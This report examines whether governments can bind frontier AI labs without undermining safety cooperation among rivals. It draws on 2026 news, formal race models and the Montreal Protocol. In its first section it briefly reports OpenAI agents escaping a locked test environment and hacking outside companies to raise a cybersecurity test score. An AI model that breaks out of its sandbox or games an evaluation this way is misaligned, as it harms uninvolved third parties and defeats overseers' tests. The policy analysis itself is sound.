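# Regulating Frontier AI While Cooperating with Competitors on Safety

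## Regulation, competition and safety cooperation: the question

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that train these models are called frontier developers, or labs. Some governments now impose binding safety rules on these companies, and others are considering it. But the labs compete with each other, and so do the countries they work in. There are some dangers that no competitor can deal with alone, because a careless rival can undo the precautions others take. The question is whether a government can bind its own most advanced developers without damaging safety cooperation with competitors, meaning the things rivals do together to reduce harm.

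By late 2026 this was a practical problem. In September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI said that AI development needs to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). This is usually called pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. None of them wants to do it alone. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,386 lab employees, says that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. Governments are in a similar position. Washington and Beijing agreed in September to hold talks on AI risks and to open a channel for AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Two months later, Euronews ran the headline *Trump rejects global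 AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

### The developers and the harms

The main US developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. All five, along with the chipmaker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety pact of September 2026, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Chinese labs often release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Regulating the developer does little about copies already on other people's computers.

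The rules are mostly about rare, very large harms. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed letting governments block models that pose unacceptable risk in any of four areas. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) lists these as cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Loss of control means an AI system pursuing something its developers did not intend, in a way they cannot stop. A small example became public in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

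Competition is itself a danger. Race dynamics are the pressure on each competitor to be less cautious because a rival may gain from its delay. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds, and showed them each other's reasons between rounds. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe, on the scale of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by late 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are.

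Saeri and colleagues warn against reading these expert opinions as real-world frequencies. The comparison between scenarios is more interesting than the levels. When the experts assumed pragmatic precautions, five risks stayed above 10%, including dangerous capabilities and AI-enabled weapons, but competitive dynamics did not. So the experts seem to think the race is one of the easier parts of the problem to fix.

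### Two kinds of competitor

A common rule is a requirement that binds every competitor in a race at once. OpenAI and Anthropic answer to the same government, which can impose a common rule on them by law. The United States and China have no government above them, so a common rule between them has to be an agreement that each side chooses to keep.

The leads in the two races also differ in size. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that US labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a US law delayed every American lab by three months, their positions relative to each other would not change. But if Chinese labs carried on as before, an American lead of 6 to 12 months would shrink by a quarter to a half. Much of the disagreement about regulation arises because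 some people are considering the race among US labs and others the race with China.

### Four kinds of cooperation

Safety cooperation comes in four kinds, from weakest to strongest:

1. Sharing information. A lab tells its rivals about an attack, a failed safeguard or some alarming behaviour in a model. The US-China incident channel would work at this level.
2. Joint testing. Rivals test each other's models, or pool their effort on shared tests. Much of the interest is in pre-release testing, which looks for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before a model becomes available.
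3. Common standards. Rivals agree on what to test for and what to do about a bad result. At present a lab usually decides this for itself in a safety framework, its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each one triggers.
4. Agreed limits on development. Rivals promise not to build something, or to build it only so fast.

The further down the list a kind of cooperation is, the more a party loses if the other side cheats. A lab loses very little if it passes on a warning and hears nothing back, but it may lose the race if it keeps to a speed limit on AI development that its rival secretly ignores. The stronger kinds of cooperation therefore depend on verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement.

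The order is only a rough guide to what is achievable. ABC News reported that Amodei ranks possible agreements between governments from easiest to hardest: a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, then testing before release, then a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The ban is formally a limit, so it belongs at the strong end of the order, but it takes away little that either government wants to keep.

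### How rules can help

The most direct way is to remove the penalty for caution. A lab that spends two extra months on testing loses customers to labs that don't. If the law requires every lab to spend those two months, none falls behind by doing so. Axios describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone might be safer if all slowed down but any lab that slows down alone loses. Formal models of AI races show when that description holds and when a common rule fixes the problem. A legal minimum also makes voluntary cooperation easier, because a lab has less reason to keep a safety method to itself when its rivals must do comparable work anyway.

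Legal duties also produce information. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes requiring developers to test their models, publish a summary of the results and bring in independent evaluators. They would also have to publish a safety framework, an evaluation of each frontier model and regular reports on their overall risk. Once every lab has to publish the same information, rivals and foreign governments can read it without relying on labs to share it voluntarily. Labs will probably share too little without such a requirement. Chatham House, the London research institute, points out that developers have strong commercial reasons to withhold what they know about their systems' capabilities.

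Labs also need a way to check whether competitors are keeping their safety commitments. No lab will let a competitor into its offices to read its training logs, but it might let an inspector in, or be required to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company, and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. If a trusted third party can confirm that a lab is keeping its commitments, it is less risky for rivals to keep theirs.

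So far, this last benefit is mostly a hope. According to Chatham House, regulators rely mostly on what developers report or on access that developers grant voluntarily, and they have far less to spend than the developers. The EU allocated €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House estimates is less than the major labs spend in a week.

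### How rules can do damage

A rule that applies to only some competitors burdens only them. How much this matters depends heavily on the rule. Publishing a safety framework takes some staff time, whereas delaying a training run sets a lab back months. An argument that mandatory delays help a lab's rivals doesn't automatically apply to publication requirements, though people often argue as if it did.

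Rules can also make companies less open. If an incident report can lead to a fine or a lawsuit, staff have a reason not to investigate too closely, and lawyers have a reason to stop safety teams at different labs from sharing information informally. The information duties described above may therefore increase formal reporting while making companies less candid. The size of this effect in AI is hard to estimate because incidents that companies conceal aren't counted.

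Activity may move abroad, too. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, say that European regulation has led numerous AI companies to refuse to release models to consumers there. Withholding products is a smaller step than moving laboratories, and the models still exist elsewhere. But fear of losing business can weaken a rule before any company leaves. France and Germany successfully lobbied to soften the AI Act's requirements for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on, and Chatham House reports that they cited competitiveness.

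Finally, antitrust law, which Europeans call competition law, may forbid the contact between labs that safety needs. It restricts agreements and conduct that reduce competition. To a competition authority, two labs that agree to delay their next models for safety reasons look much like two firms agreeing to hold back a product. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from working together even when the benefit is demonstrable.

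Some doubt the obstacle is that serious. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said his company doesn't need to wait for one before addressing safety. Between countries, export controls and secrecy laws can also hinder cooperation, because explaining how a safeguard works may mean explaining how the model works.

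### Where people stand

One camp wants binding rules first. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself and how fast the frontier may advance. The argument for a law is that companies that make promises under competitive pressure are likely to break them if the pressure grows. Some supporters of regulation are wary of Amodei as its advocate. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that an unregulated race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, but notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is currently winning it and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

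Others would start with voluntary commitments, mainly because companies can act faster than legislatures. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* with the comment that labs should begin designing coordination mechanisms "even before the USG [US government] gets involved". Voluntary practices might also spread without any law, through what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". In this theory, job candidates choose the company with the better safety practice and tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies copy it. Amodei admits that this works best for whoever is in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

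People can support voluntary action now without opposing legislation later. In September 2026, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) asked the labs for a jointly negotiated pacing framework that third parties could verify, and said this was not a replacement for government action.

A third view is that international agreement has to come first, since national rules don't bind the most important competitor. "This works only if it is done internationally," Ilya Sutskever, who heads the lab Safe Superintelligence, wrote when he signed the July statement. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends using the US-China dialogue to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. Chatham House is pessimistic, arguing that Washington has no incentive to accept outside constraints because it can regulate at home, and that Beijing cannot accept inspectors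 with access to confidential models and training processes. Its researchers think a durable system may come only after a crisis.

Some people oppose any binding restraint while a rival races. McBride and Thierer argue that states break their legal commitments when they feel threatened, that authoritarian governments would never be bound in practice, and that other countries would use American restraint to catch up or overtake. They also reject the comparison with nuclear weapons, because nuclear programmes need scarce and bulky components that inspectors can track, whereas checking an AI agreement would take deep access to models and data that no government or company is likely to give. They do think dialogue is wise, so they object to binding restraint but not to all cooperation. They wrote in January 2025, and it would be harder to play down the dangers as much as they did after the break-ins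 of July 2026, but their point about verification doesn't depend on how large the dangers are.

In a policy paper on US AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic tries to reconcile competition with cooperation by arguing that a lead of 12 to 24 months over China would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. That may be true, but a country so far behind might also see a proposed limit as a way to keep it behind.

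### Four questions

Much of this dispute is about what competitors do when a rule binds some or all of them, and past cases provide evidence. Three cases come from earlier technologies (ozone-destroying chemicals, banking and encryption, and biological and chemical weapons), and seven come from AI. The same four questions apply to each.

1. Whom did the rule bind? A rule on every serious competitor and a rule on one country's companies are different experiments.
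2. Who stayed outside? An outsider with no chance of catching up matters much less than one that is six months behind.
3. How did anyone check compliance? The answer might be inspectors, published reports, or nothing beyond each party's word.
4. What happened to cooperation? Competitors may obey a rule and still stop talking to each other, so this needs its own evidence: whether they went on to share more or less information, test together, adopt common standards or agree limits.

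## What models of an AI race predict about common rules

Models of an AI race are mainly useful for showing which assumptions an argument about regulation depends on. A game with two labs and two choices is enough to represent most of the dispute.

### A game with two labs

Suppose two labs each choose to be careful or to race. The table gives one lab's payoff, and the other lab faces the same numbers.

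| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab is careful | 3 | 0 |
| Lab races | 5 | 1 |

A lab does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 against a careful rival, and 1 instead of 0 against a racing one. The labs are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, where both race and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both were careful.

A government could also fine any lab that races. If the fine is F and the government detects racing with probability p, a racing lab expects to lose pF. Against a careful rival, a lab gets 5 − pF from racing and 3 from care, so care is better once pF exceeds 2. Against a racing rival, care is better once pF exceeds 1. When pF exceeds 2, care is therefore each lab's best choice whatever the other does. Both labs then get 3, which is more than they would get without the fine, and neither has to pay it. Detection matters as much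 as the size of the fine. The fine must exceed 4 if the government catches half of all racing, and 40 if it catches a twentieth.

Next, add a developer the government can't reach, which takes value from labs that are careful. If each careful lab loses 1.5, the rule leaves it with 1.5, which still beats the 1 it would get from an unregulated race. If each loses 2.5, the rule leaves it with 0.5, and both labs would have been better off racing. The outsider also makes the rule harder to enforce. With a loss of 1.5, the expected fine has to exceed 3.5 instead of 2, because obeying now pays less. (All this counts only what the labs get. A government that also cares about everyone else's risk might reasonably keep the rule even at a loss of 2.5.)

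The model's prediction depends heavily on the 5, the payoff for racing alone. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a lab or country that races alone may destroy itself along with everyone else, so the temptation to race is smaller than people assume. If the 5 is changed to a 2, the game becomes what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which each side does best by matching the other, so mutual care and mutual racing are both stable. The essay works out when an AI race becomes a stag hunt by comparing racing alone with nobody building at all. The probability of catastrophe has to be above 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, but only above 10% if it is nine times as bad.

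In a stag hunt, a common rule mainly has to convince each lab that the others will comply. Some lab heads talk as if this were their situation. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked if he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Chief executives' public remarks are weak evidence of their real payoffs, and a commenter on the LessWrong essay raised the good objection that a leader who thinks winning could mean not dying of old age may value the prize enormously.

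Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) also tested how people play such games. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 participants played a two-person race in which an unsafe move advanced a player 1.5 steps and a safe one only 1 step. Unsafe moves also raised the player's own chance of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The results supported neither of the predictions registered in advance. Players were no safer when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. Players tended to make unsafe moves after their rival did, and made more of them when they were behind. These last two findings are suggestive at best, because they come from exploratory analysis of a stylised game, but they fit the idea that reassurance about rivals can matter more than a larger private penalty.

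### Knowing how close the rival is

Much of the formal work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In their model, each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success no better than a disaster.

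As one would expect, risk falls as enmity falls and usually rises with the number of teams. It also falls as μ rises, because skimping on safety then gains a team less. Surprisingly, risk can rise when teams know more about capabilities. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give a disaster probability of zero when neither team knows any team's capability, including its own, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when both know both.

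A leader who can see the runner-up's position knows exactly how much safety it can keep and still win. It cuts precautions until winning would be too dangerous to be worthwhile for the runner-up, and if the lead is narrow, that leaves almost no precautions. A team that can't see its rivals' positions can't tell whether a cut would change the result, but it knows that any cut makes its own victory more dangerous.

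Sharing information is the easiest kind of safety cooperation, and the model doesn't show that all of it is harmful. The harmful information in the model is about who is ahead, not about attacks or failed safeguards. The teams also choose their safety level only once, so they can't use what they learn to restrain each other. Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust.

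*Racing to Ruin* lets firms react to each other, which partly reverses the result. Two firms keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. If each can see immediately when the other stops, there is a limit beyond which neither will go, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too. If firms learn of a stop only after a long enough delay, both may race until disaster. Knowing a rival's position is therefore dangerous when firms can respond only by cutting safety, but helpful when they can respond by stopping too. Even then, if each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival is the type that never stops, both race to disaster in every equilibrium.

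### What a common rule on speed would do

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a three-part numerical model of a race among three labs. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

1. Computing power. Each lab divides its compute between serving customers, safety research and capability research, which trains stronger models. Safety gets 5%, and the lab chooses how much goes to capability research. A larger share brings the end of the period closer, though less than one might think. Halving the share from 50% to 25% stretches 18 months to only 22.1, partly because total compute keeps doubling every six months.
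2. A shared hazard. Stronger models are more dangerous, both to train and to have around. Safety knowledge reduces the danger and builds up over time, so a lab that moves slowly reaches each level of capability knowing more. A catastrophe at any one lab wipes out all three.
3. A prize. Whoever wins commercial leadership gets a large reward, and arriving early improves the odds. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

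Each lab then has to decide if another month of delay is worth it. Gan measures this with a hurdle: how much a month's delay must reduce the total hazard before the lab will accept it. If one rule binds all three labs, the hurdle is only the ordinary cost of waiting, 0.25% a month, since somebody wins the prize in any case. A lab choosing for itself has a hurdle of

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly cost of waiting, κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. The first term is 0.75%, because each lab counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds. The second is 7.5%, from the contest for the prize. Together they come to about 8.3% a month, 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

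In the model, racing labs put 50% of their compute into capability research, finish in 18 months and run a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff cuts the research share to 0.06%, so they finish in 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 5.8%. That is close to a halt in research, and it's hard to imagine a government keeping it up for almost six years. If the rule may delay the labs by at most 12 months, they finish in 30 months and the chance of catastrophe is still 47%.

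One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If a single lab drops to 0.06% and the other two respond in their own interest, those two slow from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as the common rule would bring. The rivals slow down here, although people often assume they would speed up to exploit the gap. In the model, their response depends on how large the prize is compared with what a lab keeps if it loses. With a smaller prize, rivals can respond to modest restraint by speeding up.

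Risk also rises with the number of labs. With two labs instead of three, Gan's racing labs spend 11% on capability research and the risk is 53%. With four, they spend the maximum of 95% and the risk is 81%. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. When there are more firms, more of the pool goes to speed, and above a certain number they race even though reaching the goal has negative expected value for them. Taken alone, these results favor mergers, which competition law is meant to limit.

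### Rules on safety effort and rules on speed

Most proposals ask labs to do more safety work, and many of them don't regulate the pace of development. In Gan's model, a law that makes every lab spend 25% of its compute on safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75.0% to 53.6%. But the labs also raise capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute, which leaves none for customers. If the law also sets a common pace, the chance of catastrophe falls to 4.1%.

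The offset is probably too strong, because labs in the model lose nothing when they stop serving customers, while a real lab would lose income. But the mechanism is plausible, because a rule that makes each step safer also makes labs less afraid to take the next one quickly. If safety research becomes more productive instead of more plentiful, racing labs in the model cancel 26% to 34% of the gain by speeding up.

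Gan applies this to the White House Accord, a voluntary pact on safety controls and audits that doesn't limit speed. In the model, the Accord doesn't slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speeding up as before. It can lower risk through safety effort, within the limits just described. Writing the same commitments into law would make them binding, but each lab would still choose its own speed. The model doesn't include auditors, so it can't predict how well the Accord's audits would work.

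A rule on compute can act on both. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group, suggests that labs use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. That leaves at most 5% for capability research, and the customer minimum stops labs from taking the safety compute from customers instead. In Gan's model, the risk would be 40% if every lab kept capability research to 5%, before counting any benefit from the extra safety work. The group would also require labs to publish the results of their safety research and most of its code, so a lab that disguised capability research as safety research would have to share it with competitors.

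Publication has an even larger effect in Gan's model if every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, and the labs slow to the same pace as under the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and publication would also help foreign developers.

### How far to trust the numbers

As Gan says, his inputs are assumptions about a scenario. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to spend 50% on capability research, so the model can't be evidence that labs race this hard.

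If the baseline risk is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the gap between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. A racing lab's hurdle is about 7 times the common rule's instead of 33 times. Averaged over the two orders in which the causes can be removed, the contest for the prize accounts for 44% of the gap, down from 65%. The rest comes from each lab ignoring the danger its speed creates for the others. Below a baseline of about 11.8%, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed behaviour, because labs would go faster than 50% even without a prize for arriving early.

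The direction of the results doesn't seem to depend much on any single input, since Gan varied many of them and a common rule always beat racing. The sizes of the effects are less reliable, so the 4.1% shouldn't be read as a forecast.

### When firms hold back without a law

In Gan's model, each lab picks one research share and keeps it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and change it at any moment. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g, which is below 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a risk of disaster that can grow with the distance from the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profits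 grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise in a single measure, the effective hazard. It has two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, which equal 0.5 and 1 when α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½.

- Below 0.5, the firms race. Permanent pacing can't last, because either firm does better by breaking away.
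- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing no longer is, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

In the middle range, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone, since the other may keep racing. A rule that got both to slow down at once might need little enforcement afterwards, because each firm would want to pace as long as the other did. Below the lower cutoff, a rule has to work against the firms' interests for as long as it lasts. It might still be justified, because the firms in this model care only about their own profits, and the harm to the public from a disaster could far exceed those profits.

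Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. Labs use their newest models internally before releasing them, so rivals see progress late. Suppose the delay is six months and the safety threshold rises at half of full speed. A firm that secretly races for those six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. Its rival can then race in response, but the lead stays. Where pacing depends on the threat of retaliation, it breaks down once the delay exceeds some maximum. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, since outsiders who can see internal models shorten the delay. A transparency rule might therefore help firms restrain each other even if it doesn't limit speed. It wouldn't guarantee restraint, because in the model both firms racing is still an equilibrium, however short the delay.

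### A rival the rule doesn't reach

The two-lab game took the outsider's effect as a given number. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) tries to explain where such a number might come from, using a model of a leading country and a follower six months behind. In the model, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader halts, that source runs out as the gap closes, so the follower takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. Gan took this figure from the AI Futures Project, which estimates about a year for China, so the match between the two is not independent confirmation.

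A year of room to slow down is useful, but how a country uses it depends on the rule it adopts. Gan finds that two domestic rules, a monthly ceiling on risk and a ban on using the newest models for AI research, lower the leader's own risk but raise the world's. Both slow the leader most towards the end of the race, when models are most dangerous and the follower can catch up. Requiring minimum shares of compute for customers and safety spreads the delay more evenly.

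An agreement between the two countries avoids this only for a while. Compute keeps growing during a pause, so the later a country cheats, the faster it could catch up, and deterring it takes more and more monitoring. In Gan's example, the agreement can hold for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, but if the cost doubles, the agreement can't hold even at the start.

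The outsider may also be more regulated than is usually assumed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the lawless Chinese AI sector largely a myth, and points out that since July 2023 China has required security assessments and content reviews before companies deploy generative AI. That's a fair point, but a review before deployment doesn't necessarily slow research inside the lab, and in these race models research closes the gap.

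### What the models leave out

In the two-lab game, the government detects racing with probability p at no cost. Real regulators have to pay for enforcement, and they may decide it isn't worth the money. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) models regulators who must pay to audit properly and can choose not to. In *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026), which concerns false content instead of dangerous models, regulators increasingly do nothing as the cost of regulating rises. If p falls for this reason, deterring racing requires a larger fine.

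Companies can also capture the regulator. The AI Futures Project expects labs to pressure outside risk assessors to find their systems safe, and admits that it is difficult to build an institution that can resist this. It also worries that a hostile government could use subjective risk judgements to punish a company it dislikes, which would be harder to do under a fixed compute share. Capture could be worse than weak enforcement against every lab, because if the regulator is lenient with only one lab, the others get the 0 in the table.

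States may also want different things. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that are identical except for who is ahead, and Gan assumes the payoffs of his two countries. A government that fears dependence on a foreign power more than an accident has different payoffs from one that fears an accident more, and each may misjudge the other's. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that a race to the bottom between states is harder to regulate than one inside a country, because nobody can fine states.

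In most of these models, cooperation means only that competitors slow down together. They don't account for a safety researcher warning a competitor about a failed safeguard, or a lawyer advising against it.

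## The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, has ended almost all production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every country has joined it. The United States had regulated its own producers nine years earlier, so the same companies were subject first to a national rule and then to an international one.

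### The American aerosol ban

CFCs cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays, cleaned electronics and filled insulating foam. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), the American company DuPont had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine catalyzes the breakdown of ozone without being used up, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet radiation reaches the ground, where it can cause skin cancer.

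Producers resisted regulation. They put $3 million to $5 million into academic research and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the science to settle. DuPont warned that industries connected to CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. It also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat.

In 1975, three years before the US government banned most aerosol uses of CFCs, Johnson Wax announced that it would drop them from its sprays, and other large consumer brands followed. Most other governments did not ban these uses, and European producers such as Britain's ICI went on selling CFCs for sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American producers lost 20% of the world market because of the ban. Opponents of unilateral regulation would predict roughly this result, although American consumers were already abandoning these sprays and some of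 the loss would have happened anyway. The environmental gain was temporary, because by the mid-1980s growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than replaced the lost aerosol use.

The ban doesn't seem to have stopped rivals from sharing information. Producers built a reliable system through their trade association for reporting how much CFC they made, and DuPont's scientists later used its figures to see that output was rising again.

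### Why DuPont changed its position

In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the rules to other uses. DuPont helped organise an industry alliance against this, and the pressure for regulation soon faded. The National Academy of Sciences cut the predicted ozone loss to 2–4% in new reports, and the Reagan administration had little interest in more regulation. DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes because customers wouldn't pay more for them while CFCs were legal and cheap.

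In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. Researchers still disagreed about the cause, but the politics changed quickly. DuPont's scientists concluded in 1986 that growing production would significantly reduce ozone, and that September the company endorsed international limits.

DuPont also had commercial reasons to support international limits. Industry officials expected strict American rules if they did nothing, and DuPont did not want to face restrictions again that its foreign competitors escaped. CFCs had become a low-margin commodity, with prices flat in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much, and few rivals had the chemical engineering to make them. But there would be a market for the substitutes only if governments restricted the cheaper CFCs. European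 producers suspected that DuPont had already made a technical breakthrough, and at first they accepted only limits that left room for growth.

DuPont still opposed a complete phase-out. In February 1988, three senators reminded it of its old promise. On 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", in a letter that Greenpeace's paper *Du Pont* quotes. Later that month an international scientific panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7–3%, and by up to 6% in winter. Less than a week later, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFC production.

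A DuPont official testified that nobody discussed the financial effect that week. Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had effectively made the decision in 1986, when it turned to substitutes. The two accounts are compatible, since new evidence explains the timing and the substitutes explain why DuPont could afford to act on that evidence.

### What the treaty required

The treaty limited each country's production and its consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. Under the original text, published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1990), the limits took effect only after at least 11 parties accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified. A country could therefore ratify early without being the only one bound. The parties then tightened the timetable twice in five years.

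| Agreement | Limits on the main CFCs in industrial countries, compared with 1986 |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze in 1989, 20% cut from 1993, 50% cut from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% cut from 1995, 85% from 1997, full phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% cut from 1994, full phase-out by 1996 |

Expert panels made this possible by reviewing the science, technology and economics, which the treaty requires at least every four years. A large enough majority of the parties can then tighten the limits on a listed chemical for everyone, without a new round of ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment that countries must ratify. Amendments to the *1987 Montreal Protocol* (1987) have since added HCFCs, early substitutes that still do some damage to ozone, and HFCs, which don't harm ozone but warm the climate, to the list of controlled chemicals.

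Developing countries with low consumption got a ten-year delay in complying. At first many still objected, since industrial countries used more than 80% of CFCs and had caused most of the problem. In 1990 the industrial countries agreed to set up a fund to pay for the poorer countries' transition. But they refused to make their companies license the new technology, which protected DuPont and the other large producers.

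In August 1988 the EPA ordered domestic cuts that mirrored the treaty's terms, according to *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology from the New Jersey Institute of Technology. The United States later moved ahead of the treaty again. With DuPont's encouragement, it announced in 1992 that it would stop production by the end of 1995, and the other industrial countries adopted nearly the same date that November.

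### Why joining became the better choice

A country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol could have kept making cheap CFCs while other countries paid to protect the ozone layer. The economist Scott Barrett (2000) points out that treaties are voluntary in two senses, because a state can decline to join or can join and not comply. An effective treaty therefore has to make both joining and complying worthwhile.

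The Montreal Protocol's trade rules penalized countries that refused to cut CFCs. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, members had to ban CFC imports from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Bans on products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, were to come later. Non-members that could show they met the same limits were eligible for an exemption, so they could avoid the bans without signing.

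Some invented numbers show how trade restrictions change the choice. Suppose the cuts cost a country 3 more than it gains from them, its trade in the affected goods is worth 6, and a share m of that trade is with treaty members. If the country stays out, it loses 6m. If it joins, it pays 3 and loses its trade with non-members, 6(1 − m). Joining is better when

6m > 3 + 6(1 − m)

which means when m is above 75%. If a fund covers the cost of 3, the threshold drops to 50%. Below the threshold each country prefers to stay out, and above it each prefers to join. The trade rules therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt. The two-thirds condition helped to get membership past the threshold.

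India fits this account. It planned to expand CFC production and at first refused to join, but signed in 1992 as its potential export market shrank and members promised payments, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. The two came at about the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered more. Duncan Brack's study *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* concludes that the trade provisions helped significantly to attract signatories.

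### Results

The world produced 2.28 billion pounds of CFCs, about a million tonnes, in 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. After the parties met in November 2026, the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, reported that countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The parties have also continued to cooperate, agreeing at that meeting on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, though $335 million of this was unspent money carried over.

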